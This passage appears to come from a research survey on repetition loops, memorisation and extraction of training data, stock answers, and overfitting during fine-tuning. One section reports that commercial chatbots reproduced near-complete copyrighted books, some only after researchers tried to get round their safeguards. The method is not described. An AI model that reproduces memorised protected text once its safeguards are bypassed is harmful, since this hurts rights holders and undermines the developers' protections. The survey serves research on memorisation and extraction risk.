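Across eight models, the method detected 64% to 76% of statement loops before they began, on average 37 to 51 sentences ahead. It also wrongly flagged 24% to 34% of normal answers. The test used roughly equal numbers of looping and normal answers, but loops are much rarer in ordinary use. If 5% of answers were going to loop, the detector with the fewest false alarms would correctly flag 37 answers in 1,000 and wrongly flag 228. That might be accurate enough to justify a minor adjustment, such as a slightly higher temperature, but not cutting the answer off.

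### Training against loops

Sampling reduces circular reasoning much less than it reduces literal repetition. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) counted how many failed answers to AIME problems kept returning to a partial solution the model had already rejected. For a 1.5B DeepSeek distilled model, the share was 83% with greedy decoding and 48% with top-p sampling. For the 7B version, it was 52% and 38%.

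Some developers have added a training stage to reduce repetition loops. *Jais 3* (2026), the report on a family of Arabic-centred models, describes a recipe from Liquid AI. The company attributes loops to a combination of over-trained tokens such as "Wait", self-reinforcement and low temperatures. Developers collect the model's own loops and find the token where each one begins. Training then lowers the probability of that token in favour of other tokens that were already plausible under the model, while keeping the remaining logits close to their old values.

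This should work well when the model ranks a good alternative second, but it helps less when the model never learned the right step. If training removed the easy repeat from the five-option student above, the probability of each hard step would rise from 0.14 to 0.20. The student would stop looping but still be wrong four times out of five. For such cases, Pipis and colleagues suggest adding short hints to the teaching material at the places where the student predicts the teacher's reasoning badly.

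Methods that look for repeated text can also miss part of the problem. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) ran a 26-billion-parameter model 48 times on three prompts known to cause loops, with limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens. The model finished normally in 14 runs and repeated the same text until it reached the limit in 17. In the other 17, it was still correcting itself at the limit but had not entered a word-for-word loop.

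## Recited passages and stock answers, 2019 to 2026

A model in a loop repeats what it has just written. Models can also repeat text from their training data, such as a licence agreement, a page of a novel or someone's phone number. Similarly, a model may give a stock answer, such as the well-known solution to a puzzle that the user has changed.

### How a passage becomes reproducible

A small rise in the probability of each token can make a whole passage much easier to reproduce. If a model gives every token of a 50-token passage a probability of 90%, sampling produces the full passage about once in 200 attempts, because 0.9⁵⁰ is 0.005. At 99% per token, it does so 61% of the time. Each copy of the passage in the training data raises these probabilities. Greedy decoding can reproduce a passage after fewer copies, since the correct token only has to be the most probable one at each step.

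*The Secret Sharer* (2018) measured this with planted text. The researchers added the sentence "The random number is 281265017" to a small training set. They then compared the model's probability for that sentence with its probabilities for all the sentences that differed only in the nine digits. The planted number ranked first out of a billion and was about 15 times as probable as the runner-up. They expressed such results as

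exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank)

which is about 30 for the top rank among a billion candidates and falls by 1 each time the rank number doubles. One copy in the training set was enough to reach this maximum.

A model cannot use general skill to predict a random number, so high exposure is clear evidence of memorisation. In a run on a smaller sample of the data, exposure peaked after ten passes, when held-out loss was lowest, and fell slightly when the model began to overfit. Weight decay, a standard method that penalises large parameters, reduced the overfitting but did not affect exposure.

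The effect of a few copies of a phrase depends on how much other text is in the training data. The same researchers tested Smart Compose, Google's system for completing sentences in emails, which had trained on billions of word sequences. It showed no sign of memorising planted phrases that made up about one in a billion sequences. A phrase planted 10,000 times became about 1,000 times as probable as a random one, but was still far from a likely suggestion.

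Held-out loss, the usual test for overfitting, can keep falling while a model trains repeatedly on the same text. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) reports that small models trained on 100 million distinct tokens reached their lowest held-out loss after 59 passes over the data. By then, training had pushed the models 59 times towards reproducing each passage, but the test had shown no overfitting.

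### Size, repetition and prompt length

Carlini, Lee and colleagues made the first broad measurements of memorisation in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022). They prompted GPT-Neo models, an open family with 125 million to 6 billion parameters, with the beginnings of passages from the training data. They counted a passage as memorised if greedy decoding produced the next 50 tokens exactly. To study the effect of repetition, they chose many passages that appeared many times in that data.

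Each tenfold increase in model size raised the share of passages reproduced by 19 percentage points. Passages were also easier to recover when they had more copies in the training data or when the prompt was longer. The largest model completed 33% of passages after 50 tokens of context and 65% after 450, so a short prompt can miss text that the model has memorised.

Better guessing didn't explain most of these matches. GPT-2, which had trained on different web text, completed about 6% of the same passages, mostly number sequences and common phrases, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%. Carlini and colleagues estimated from a separate random sample that the largest model could reproduce at least 1% of its training data.

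These trends don't carry over well from one family of models to another. A 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo model reproduced 53.6% of passages with 100 copies in the training data, while a T5 model of similar size, which learns by filling in blanks, reproduced 3.5%. Meta trained its OPT models on a deduplicated dataset that only partly overlapped with GPT-Neo's. The 66-billion-parameter OPT model reproduced less of GPT-Neo's training data than the smallest GPT-Neo model did. This could be because the deduplication worked or because small differences between the datasets mattered a lot, and the experiment couldn't separate the two explanations.

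### Is memorisation a form of overfitting?

Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues (2022), in *Memorization Without Overfitting*, trained models of up to 13 billion parameters on Wikipedia text and measured how much each had memorised before its held-out loss began to rise. Larger models had generally memorised more by that point, but the researchers counted a token as memorised whenever it was the model's top prediction. A good model also predicts many tokens correctly in text it wasn't trained on, so some of the increase may reflect better general prediction. Two other results are clearer evidence of memorisation. Models learned nouns and numbers fastest, and they memorised text faster when each training example began with a unique label. Names and numbers may work like these labels, by identifying the text.

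An artificial language makes it possible to separate learning a grammar from memorising strings. *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models* (2026) used training strings generated by a known grammar, and calculated that perfect knowledge of that grammar would save 14.51 bits per string compared with a model that knew nothing. If a model saves more than that on its training strings, it must have stored something about the strings themselves.

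The strongest evidence on the other side comes from the diffusion language model in *The Physics of Data and Tasks*, which began copying at about the time its held-out loss began to rise. With more training text, copying started proportionally later. The results probably differ because this model was trained on all its texts equally often, whereas web data contains thousands of copies of some passages and one copy of most others. A model trained on web data can therefore learn a few passages far too closely while its average predictions for new text are still improving. The disagreement is partly about the word "overfitting", because the usual definition doesn't cover a model that has overfitted only those few passages.

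The apparent effect of repetition on memorisation depends on how memorisation is measured. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* found that frequent strings looked more memorised than rare ones under a fixed loss threshold, but about equally memorised when the threshold accounted for general learning.

Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, looked at why some passages need many copies and others don't. They broke down the effect of each training update on the loss for a given passage:

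change in loss = −|g| × |u| × cos θ

Here |g| is how sensitive the passage's loss is to changes in the parameters, |u| is the size of the update, and θ is the angle between the update and the direction that would lower the loss fastest. An update in that direction helps the model learn the passage, one at right angles to it leaves the loss unchanged, and one in the opposite direction makes the model forget the passage.

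Eichin and colleagues studied 128 passages in Pythia-1B, an open model with published training data and versions saved throughout training. When a memorised passage had more than five copies, updates from other text tended to work against the memorisation, so the model needed repeated exposure to keep the passage. Memorised passages with five copies or fewer were little overwritten, because updates from other text were on average nearly at right angles to the passage's own. This also suggests how a model can store a passage without harming its other predictions. The evidence is indirect, though, because the researchers simulated the updates from the saved versions instead of recording the original ones.

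Memorisation also began within the first 1% of training, when the model's loss on memorised passages diverged from its loss on comparable ones. By step 10,000, when its scores on a basic grammar test first levelled off, the model already ranked the correct token first at more than 80% of positions in the memorised passages. Stopping training early enough to prevent memorisation would have left a model that could barely use English.

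### Why rare examples may have to be memorised

In *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019), Vitaly Feldman argued that a model may need to memorise some examples to predict new ones well. Feldman counts an example as memorised if a model gets it right after training on it but would probably get it wrong if it had been left out of the training data. In many kinds of data, a few categories are very common and many are rare. A photo collection might contain thousands of pictures of sparrows and only one of a rare bird. The model can't work out that bird's name from general patterns, so it has to remember the one labelled example.

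Rare categories can matter a lot together, even if each hardly matters alone. Suppose 10% of future photos show bird species that appeared exactly once in training. A model that learned nothing from those single examples would get nearly all of those photos wrong, so its overall accuracy couldn't be much above 90%. Training also can't separate the rare examples that will be useful later from those that won't, so the model may store a useless one, such as a stranger's phone number.

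Feldman's theorem concerns classification, where the model memorises a label, so it doesn't directly imply that a language model must store whole pages. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, adds that memorising can hurt performance when many labels are wrong, and that it's unclear how far the theory applies to typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends the argument, suggesting that a model can combine rare things it has memorised to handle cases it has never seen. These arguments make it plausible that preventing all memorisation during training would reduce accuracy, but they don't show that reciting a novel has any benefit.

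### How the decoding rule changes the count

Carlini and colleagues found that beam search with 100 beams recovered less than two percentage points more text than greedy decoding, on average. This made the decoding rule look unimportant, but both rules return the same single text however often someone asks. With sampling, every attempt is a new chance. If a passage has a probability q of appearing in one sample, its chance of appearing at least once in n independent samples is

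1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

A passage with a 1% chance per sample may never appear under greedy decoding. It has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 100 samples, and a 95% chance in 299 samples.

*Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) compares greedy decoding with top-k sampling. In one example, greedy decoding reproduced the first 36 tokens of a 50-token passage. The correct 37th token had the second-highest probability, so greedy decoding picked a different one and never returned to the original text. With top-k sampling, the same model produced the whole passage 16.2% of the time.

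They then tested 10,000 emails from the training data of Pythia 2.8B. Greedy decoding reproduced 1.3% of them, while top-k sampling could reproduce up to 9.04% given enough attempts. But the greedy figure overstates how many emails a user would get from only a few samples. It took about 17 samples per email for 1.3% of the emails to have an even chance of appearing, and about 169 for that many to be almost certain to appear.

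The decoding rule can reverse a comparison between models. Pythia 1B reproduced more emails than GPT-Neo 1.3B under greedy decoding, but fewer under repeated sampling, whatever the number of samples. Hayes and colleagues also checked that the model wasn't reproducing emails by luck simply because it had so many attempts. With 500,000 samples per email, 4.4% of the training emails had at least a 90% chance of appearing, compared with 0.3% of emails from a collection the model hadn't seen.

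Requiring an exact match is also strict, since a copy with one changed comma fails. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (March 2026), Cooper, Lemley and colleagues described a way to count such near copies. Estimating their total probability by sampling can take about 100,000 samples per passage. The researchers instead used beam search with a width of 20, limited at each step to the 40 tokens that top-k sampling would allow. They then added up the probabilities of all the resulting texts that were within five token edits of the original. This sum is a lower bound on the true total, because the search may have dropped some near copies. The method takes about as much computation as drawing 20 samples.

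Beam search stays close to the model's top choices, which gave poor results for stories but makes it suitable here. A token that isn't the model's first choice has a probability of at most one half. Ten such tokens would bring the probability of a text below 0.1%, since 0.5¹⁰ is 0.00098. Any 50-token text with a probability of at least 0.1% must therefore follow the model's first choice at 41 steps or more.

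The table shows how much the method changes the result for OLMo 2 32B, an open model, on 10,000 passages from Wikipedia articles in its training data. For sampling, a passage counts if its probability is at least 0.1%.

| What counts as a copy | Greedy decoding | Top-k sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.61% | 1.42% |
| At most five token edits | 1.62% | 2.57% |

Figures for the same model and passages thus differ by a factor of four, depending on the measure. For one passage from *The Great Gatsby*, Meta's Llama 1 13B produced the exact text in 14% of samples and text within five edits of it in at least 72%. Greedy decoding produced one of the near copies, so the strictest measure, a test for exact greedy matches, would have recorded no memorisation.

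### Whole books

Average rates also hide large differences between individual works. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 open models on 200 books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that several developers had used for training. At short intervals through each book, they gave the model 50 tokens and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. The table shows how much of a book lay within passages that reached a given probability.

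| Model | Book | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Most models had memorised very little of most books. Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce only about 0.6% of random passages from Books3, yet it had memorised almost all of George Orwell's *1984*. Being able to reproduce most of a book's passages doesn't by itself mean that a model can write out the whole book, because the test supplies the correct preceding text each time. But Cooper and colleagues also got Llama 3.1 70B to generate a nearly perfect copy of a *Harry Potter* book from its first few words.

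Commercial chatbots have safeguards that these open base models lack, including training to refuse and filters on their output. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four of these chatbots in August and September 2025. Their most successful runs recovered 95.8% of the same *Harry Potter* book nearly word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. Gemini and Grok continued the text even though the researchers made no attempt to get round their safeguards. Claude and GPT-4.1 did so only after such an attempt, and GPT-4.1 refused to go on after the first chapter.

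These results were unusually high. Across 11 books still in copyright, most experiments recovered 10% or less, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced almost the full text of two of them. The researchers used different settings for each model, so the figures can't be used to rank the models by how much they had memorised. All four models are now old, and the results may not hold for their successors. But the experiments do show that commercial models had stored entire books, and that safeguards didn't reliably stop them from reproducing the text.

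### Memory or good prediction

A model can also match its training text through ordinary prediction. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (July 2026), Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues proposed comparing training text with similar text that the model can't have seen. They gave OLMo 2 32B the beginnings of 5,000 Wikipedia passages from before its training cutoff and 5,000 from after it. With greedy decoding, it reproduced the next ten tokens exactly for 7.54% of the older passages and 1.84% of the newer ones, so about a quarter of the apparent memorisation could be good guessing. For 50-token continuations, the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%, which makes a long match much better evidence of memorisation than a short one.

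For books, the comparison was a later book by the same author. A passage counted as memorised if its probability was higher than that of any passage in the later book, excluding quotations from older works. By this standard, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*. Some of these passages had probabilities of around 10⁻²¹, far too low to show up in sampling. Only 12.3% of the book lay within passages that had a 95% chance of appearing in 100,000 attempts.

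Cooper and colleagues argue that a match is evidence of memorisation only if it is much more probable than matches with comparable unseen text. This comparison helps correct some researchers' mistake of treating every short match as memorisation. It also helps correct the opposite mistake of arguing that matches prove little because models can complete, word for word, texts that weren't in their training data. Cooper and colleagues reply that such texts often have near copies in the training data. Their method depends on finding a fair comparison, which isn't always possible. For example, there can be no new Sherlock Holmes stories by Arthur Conan Doyle to use as unseen text.

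### Deduplication and filters

Many recited passages appear repeatedly in the training data, so developers can reduce recitation by removing the copies. Carlini and colleagues tested this on models from *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021). A model trained on all the copies reproduced 3.6% of the passages that appeared fewer than 35 times in the original data, while a model trained after the removal of repeated 50-token strings reproduced 1.2%. Deduplication didn't help with passages that had more than about 100 copies, probably because many of those copies differed slightly and escaped removal.

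According to *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022), most developers of large models who described their data in enough detail were already removing duplicates. The paper recommends removing them even if the model's scores don't improve, because this reduces leaks of training data. But removing repeated documents entirely can make a model worse. In an experiment with simple children's stories, *Memorization Sinks* (2025) found that a model trained without repeated documents had a higher held-out loss than one trained with them.

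The researchers therefore tried to keep the documents but isolate the memorisation. They steered it into particular neurons during training and switched those neurons off afterwards. The model then predicted new stories about as well as an ordinary model. Its loss on the repeated stories rose from near zero to about 66% of the loss of a model that hadn't memorised them, so some memorisation remained.

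Differential privacy gives stronger protection. It limits how much any one example can change the model and adds random noise to every update. In the experiments with planted numbers, it reduced exposure from 31 to about 3 or less, but the held-out loss rose from 1.17 to at least 1.26. Differential privacy also gives little protection to text that appears many times in the training data, because its guarantee covers one example at a time.

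Output filters block generated text that matches a protected work. A filter that looks only for exact matches will miss near copies. In the beam search study, 1,606 passages from *The Great Gatsby* reached the 0.1% threshold for Llama 2 70B only when near copies counted. For 80% of these, top-k sampling could not produce the exact text. Many of the near copies differed from the original only in details such as the spacing around a dash. A looser filter would catch them but would also block more legitimate quotations. An output filter also leaves the text in the model, and anyone who can download the model can run it without the filter.

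### The famous answer to a changed question

A model can also memorise the connection between a familiar question and its answer. In one well-known riddle, a father and son are in a car accident and the father dies. At the hospital, the surgeon says, "I can't operate on this boy, he's my son." The surgeon is the boy's mother. If a user changes the riddle so that the surgeon is the boy's father, and the model still answers "his mother", it has given a stock answer.

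A model trained on the original riddle can make this error even if the changed wording shifts its prediction towards the right answer. Suppose "mother" follows in 99 of every 100 training texts that resemble the riddle, and "father" in the other one. If the changed wording makes "father" 20 times as likely relative to "mother", the odds still favour "mother" by about 5 to 1. Sampling would then give the right answer about one time in six, and greedy decoding would never give it.

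In 2025, Kai Yan and colleagues tested whether models recite stock answers with *RoR-Bench*, which pairs simple reasoning problems with slightly reworded versions that have different answers. Leading models, including OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, could lose 60% of their performance when a single phrase changed. For *MATH-Perturb*, published the same year, Kaixuan Huang and colleagues altered 279 difficult competition problems so that the original solution method no longer worked. The accuracy of OpenAI's o1-mini fell by about 16%, though some of that drop may have occurred because the new problems were harder.

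Rewritten benchmarks test for a different problem, contamination, in which test questions or close copies of them have got into the training data. In 2024, Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI wrote GSM1k, a new set of school mathematics problems designed to match the style and difficulty of GSM8K. Some models' accuracy was up to 8% lower on the new problems, but the strongest models showed little difference. Models that gave higher probabilities to the text of GSM8K problems tended to show larger drops, which suggests that they had partly memorised the benchmark. The design resembles the comparison of older and newer Wikipedia passages, but it measures correct answers instead of exact matches.

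A model can do well on GSM1k, whose new questions need familiar methods, and still fail on altered riddles, which keep familiar wording but need an unfamiliar answer. Removing benchmark questions from the training data would do little to reduce stock answers, since the riddles are all over the web for reasons unrelated to benchmarks.

The rival explanation is that the model gives too little weight to the prompt. If so, it should also miss small changes in obscure puzzles, and its wrong answers shouldn't match the famous solution especially often. Memorisation should instead produce errors mainly on famous puzzles, and those errors should repeat the usual answers. The two causes can also work together, because familiar wording may lead the model to miss the change. Asking the model to restate the question before answering can help separate them. A model that restates the changed condition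 correctly and then gives the famous answer hasn't missed the change, though it may have treated it as a misquotation.

Material in the prompt can cause a similar error. Huang and colleagues found that models were more likely to apply the old method when the prompt included the original problem and its solution as an example. In that case, the model could have copied the method from the prompt without having memorised it in training.

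These tests used models from 2024 and early 2025, so they show that stock answers occurred but not how common they are in the chatbots of December 2026. Repeating the tests with the same puzzles wouldn't settle that either, because the altered versions have been public for over a year and newer models may have learned their answers too.

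## Overfitting in fine-tuning, for better and worse, 2022 to 2026

The textbook advice for avoiding overfitting is to stop training when the loss on held-out examples starts to rise. This matters most in fine-tuning, where good examples are scarce and developers often train on them several times. According to *Loop the Loopies!* (2026), conventional fine-tuning often begins to overfit between the second and fourth epochs (full passes over the training examples).

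Developers save a copy of the model at regular intervals during training and keep the one with the best result on held-out data. *HelpSteer3* (2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B to give feedback on other models' answers, saving a copy every 200 steps and keeping the one from step 1,400 of 1,858.

*Vectorizing Classical Tamil* (2026) describes harmful overfitting in a model that writes commentary on classical Tamil verses. Over 20 epochs of fine-tuning, the training loss fell from 5.78 to 1.86. The held-out loss was lowest at epoch 4, at 9.42, and rose to 9.79 by epoch 20, so the researchers went back to the version from epoch 4. They then inspected five commentaries on verses outside the training data. Four began with the same phrase, and the outputs contained long passages copied from training texts, often about unrelated verses. Stopping early was not enough to fix the model, since a held-out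 loss of 9.42 means that it typically gave the correct token a probability of about 1 in 12,000.

Overfitted chatbots sound similar. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) includes an exercise in which students raise the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, until a small model overfits and produces "template-shaped slop".

### InstructGPT trains past the warning

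OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, past the point where textbooks advise stopping. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with answers written by contractors. The held-out loss showed overfitting after one epoch, but they trained for 16. The extra epochs improved both people's ratings and the scores from a reward model, which is trained to predict people's preferences. The researchers chose the final version by its reward score instead of its held-out loss.

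The loss was a poor guide to quality here because it measures how much probability the model gives to one contractor's exact wording. One prompt in the paper asks for five ideas for regaining enthusiasm for a career, which has many good answers. A model can give less probability to the contractor's five ideas while its own five get better.

Overfitting did harm the reward model. Contractors ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, so each answer appeared in several pairwise comparisons. When the researchers shuffled all the comparisons together, the reward model overfitted within a single epoch. Putting all the comparisons for a prompt into the same training step prevented this and made the model more accurate on held-out comparisons. A reward model is built to predict such comparisons, so its held-out loss measures what the developers want from it, whereas the held-out loss of a model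 that writes measures how well it predicts somebody else's text.

### Hyperfitting

Carlsson, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Hyperfitting Phenomenon*, took overfitting much further. They fine-tuned base models on 2,000 random 256-token passages of fiction for 20 epochs, until the training loss was close to zero. They kept the learning rate very low to preserve what the models had learned in pre-training. By the usual measure, loss on held-out text, the models never improved and ended up far worse.

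The researchers gave the models the first 32 tokens of 300 texts from Wikipedia, fiction and BBC News. Human raters compared each continuation with the original author's. The table shows how often they judged the model's version at least as good, for texts totalling 256 tokens. The last column gives the models' perplexity on the openings before and after hyperfitting.

| Model | Original, greedy | Original, top-p | Hyperfitted, greedy | Perplexity |
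|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 4.9% | 21.1% | 34.3% | 245 → 467 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 17.1% | 35.6% | 45.2% | 34 → 545 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.6% | 38.5% | 42.9% | 36 → 389 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 34.4% | – | 52.4% | 29 → 255 |

With greedy decoding, the hyperfitted TinyLlama did as well as an unmodified Llama more than 60 times its size. The unmodified models mostly failed by looping. The unmodified TinyLlama continued one story by writing "He had to tell her he was going to be a dad" over and over. The hyperfitted version wrote a scene about a wedding.

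The hyperfitted model's advantage over sampling is less certain. For Llama 3.1 8B it was 4.4 points, and it disappeared in 128-token texts, where raters accepted 50.1% of the hyperfitted model's continuations and 50.5% of the sampled ones. The sampling baseline used a top-p of 0.9, a top-k of 50 and a temperature of 0.7. Low temperatures encourage loops, so less restrictive settings might have narrowed the gap further.

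The hyperfitted models rarely reproduced their training passages. Fewer than 2% of their texts shared more than ten tokens in a row with the 2,000 passages, although the longest match was 40 tokens. When the researchers added a filter that stopped the model from continuing any five-token match, the share of acceptable texts from Llama 3.1 8B fell from 42.9% to 41.2%.

The choice of training passages affected how often raters accepted a model's texts. In a separate comparison, they accepted 40.7% of texts from a Llama model hyperfitted on fiction, 50.9% from one hyperfitted on Wikipedia and 66.3% from one hyperfitted on news. The news version did best on all three kinds of text, even on fiction. The order of the passages also had a large effect. Swapping two of them changed the model's top prediction at about 30% of positions.

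Hyperfitting lowered scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 65.4% to 58.9%, though DeepSeek lost only about two points. Raters chose the continuation they preferred, so a fluent falsehood could do well. In one published sample, the hyperfitted Llama model wrote that the Twelfth Amendment to the US Constitution was meant to correct the "three-fifths rule". The original model had correctly written that the amendment made electors vote separately for president and vice president.

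### Why perplexity can worsen while the text improves

Perplexity on human text can get worse while greedy output gets better, because greedy decoding uses only the model's first choice.

Suppose that human authors continue "In the box she found a" with "ring", "letter", "key" or "map" equally often. An ordinary model gives each of these words a probability of 0.18, but it gives "box" 0.28, because that word has just appeared. Its perplexity on the human texts is 1/0.18, or 5.6, yet greedy decoding always writes "box". A hyperfitted model gives "ring" 0.97, the other three words 0.01 each and "box" almost nothing. Its perplexity is much worse:

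exp( −(ln 0.97 + 3 ln 0.01) / 4 ) ≈ 32

But greedy decoding now writes "ring", which is a perfectly good word.

Measurements on real models fit this pattern. On the 300 original texts, hyperfitting raised the average probability of Llama 3.1 8B's most likely token from 48% to 74% and lowered its entropy from 3.47 to 1.46, while its perplexity rose from 13 to 103. In a passage about Manchester City, hyperfitting raised the probability that "United" would follow "Manchester" from 42% to 93% and lowered that of "City" from 21% to 2%. The loss on "City", the correct token, therefore rose from 1.6 to 3.9.

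Part of the increase in perplexity comes from overconfidence, which a higher temperature can undo. At a temperature of 3, the hyperfitted model in the box example would have a perplexity of about 5, slightly lower than the ordinary model's, and its most likely next word would still be "ring".

Perplexity can also mislead in the other direction. If researchers compute it on a model's own output, repetitive loops get the best scores, as GPT-2's greedily decoded text did. Perplexity is a better guide when the probabilities matter, for example when the text comes from plain sampling. In a thousand plain samples, the hyperfitted model above would write "ring" about 970 times, whereas human authors would use it 250 times.

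### Reordering tokens

Because hyperfitted models have such low entropy, hyperfitting might simply work like a low temperature. In May 2026, Li, Ding and colleagues tested this idea on TinyLlama in *Beyond Temperature*. They trained the model on 2,000 passages for 260 epochs, then lowered the original model's temperature until its entropy matched that of the hyperfitted one. They measured lexical variety with the type-token ratio, the number of different tokens in a text divided by the total number.

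| Version of TinyLlama | Entropy | Type-token ratio | Repeated token pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.08 | 0.400 | 59% |
| Original, temperature 0.59 | 0.88 | 0.397 | 60% |
| Hyperfitted | 0.86 | 0.684 | 14% |

Lowering the temperature to sharpen the original model's distribution did not make its text more varied. With greedy decoding it could not have, because temperature never changes which token ranks first. Hyperfitting did change the greedy text, so it must have changed the ranking of the tokens.

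Hyperfitting changed the model's first choice of token at 43% of steps. In a sample of 256 steps, 26% of the tokens the hyperfitted model chose had ranked between second and tenth in the original model, and 13% had ranked lower than tenth, a few of them below 200th.

The new order could have come from a fixed preference for certain words. To test this, Li, Ding and colleagues took the 500 tokens that had risen most in the ranking and added part of their average change in logit to the original model. The type-token ratio fell from 0.449 to 0.409 with 1% of the change and to 0.215 with 50%. Favouring the same words everywhere made repetition worse, which suggests that hyperfitting promotes different words in different contexts. The evidence is fairly thin because the test used 20 texts per setting and did not include the full change.

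The largest changes inside the network were in the last layer. The researchers therefore applied LoRA, which trains small add-on matrices and leaves the original parameters unchanged, to only the last five layers. Google's Gemma 2 2B then reached a type-token ratio of 0.608, almost the same as with full hyperfitting (0.610), but TinyLlama reached only 0.469.

The effect is stronger in some models than in others. Full hyperfitting of Qwen2.5-1.5B raised the type-token ratio from 0.315 to 0.434, but the share of repeated token pairs fell only from 66% to 65%. The experiments on the mechanism also covered only models with up to 8 billion parameters, and nearly all the tests used open-ended prose.

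The type-token ratio, a measure of word variety, is useful for finding loops but much less useful for recognising good prose, since a random list of words would have a ratio close to 1. Hyperfitted Llama 3.2 3B had similar ratios on two sets of stories, 0.651 and 0.609, but its MAUVE scores for resemblance to human writing were 27 and 91 out of 100. Carlsson and colleagues found that raters never agreed that a text was good if its ratio was below about 0.4, but did agree that some texts with high ratios were bad.

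Ordinary chat training provides much of the gain in vocabulary variety that hyperfitting does. In the longer texts, the base version of DeepSeek 7B had a type-token ratio of 0.32, and the official chat version had 0.56. Hyperfitting the chat version raised its ratio to 0.63.

### Many epochs for long reasoning

Repeated training can also help with tasks that have a right answer. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned base models on worked examples of step-by-step reasoning. They trained every model for 51,200 steps but varied the number of different examples. The table shows average accuracy on two years of the AIME mathematics contest and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

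| Epochs × examples | Olmo 3 7B: training tokens predicted correctly | Olmo 3 7B: accuracy | Qwen3 4B: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 51,200 | 75.7% | 17.2% | 8.4% |
| 8 × 6,400 | 92.2% | 36.5% | 29.1% |
| 32 × 1,600 | 100% | 38.8% | 22.9% |
| 128 × 400 | 100% | 38.4% | 12.4% |

Training repeatedly on a small fraction of the data more than doubled Olmo's accuracy, even though its held-out loss rose substantially. The researchers had tuned the learning rate for a single epoch on the full data, which, if anything, put repeated training at a disadvantage. The gains stopped once the model predicted every training token correctly, and further epochs then seriously damaged the smaller Qwen model.

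Much of the improvement came from the models learning to finish their answers. After one epoch, the Olmo models finished only 24% of their answers within 30,000 tokens. An unfinished answer counts as wrong, so their accuracy could not have exceeded 24%. After 32 epochs, they finished about 89%. Training on reasoning that ended in a wrong answer worked about as well as training on correct reasoning, which also suggests that the models learned more about how to carry out a long chain of reasoning than about mathematics. Kopiczko and colleagues regard the full explanation as an open problem.

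*AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) had reported a milder version of the effect. The model's accuracy in mathematics and programming rose until the fifth or sixth epoch. The paper suggested that the likely reason was exposure bias, the mismatch between training text and the model's own output.

This much repetition does not help on other tasks. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) fine-tuned models on four companies' own tasks, including customer support and writing documentation. Past about two epochs, the held-out loss rose, output quality did not improve, and the models became worse at following general instructions. Adding new examples lowered the loss but did not make more epochs worthwhile. Repetition may have helped more in the reasoning experiments because the answers were longer. A model that has to end a chain of thousands of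 tokens has a lot to learn about form, and repetition seems to teach form well.

O'Neill and colleagues also tested when held-out loss predicts quality. They compared one-epoch runs that used the same model, data and fine-tuning method but different learning rates and batch sizes. Runs with a lower loss generally had better output, with rank correlations between −0.38 and −0.88. Loss did not reliably predict quality across model families. On some tasks, Llama base models had a lower loss than Qwen models of similar size, but their answers scored lower. Held-out loss is therefore a sound way to choose a learning rate for one model, but developers have to examine the model's output to decide how many epochs to train for.

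### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on a single subject can leave a bias that affects a model even when it reads unrelated text. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 models fine-tuned in this way, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The subjects included invented facts about baking, risky financial advice and a word-guessing game. The researchers ran 10,000 ordinary web texts through each model and through the same model before fine-tuning. They then averaged the difference between the two models' activations (the numbers a network computes in its layers as it processes text) at each of the first five tokens.

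This average difference clearly reflected the training data. Adding a multiple of it to the fine-tuned model's activations made the model write text similar to its training examples. The model trained on financial advice, for example, wrote about high-growth stocks when asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist.

The traces were much harder to find in normal conversation. An AI agent that received the activation results and could send each model five prompts identified the general subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models. An agent that could only chat with the models identified it for 39%, even with 50 prompts.

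Minder and colleagues suspected overfitting. If every training example is about baking, a model can lower its loss by leaning towards baking all the time. To test this, they removed the bias and measured what happened to the loss. If d is the average difference scaled to length 1, they replaced each activation h of the fine-tuned model with

h − ((h − h₀) · d) d

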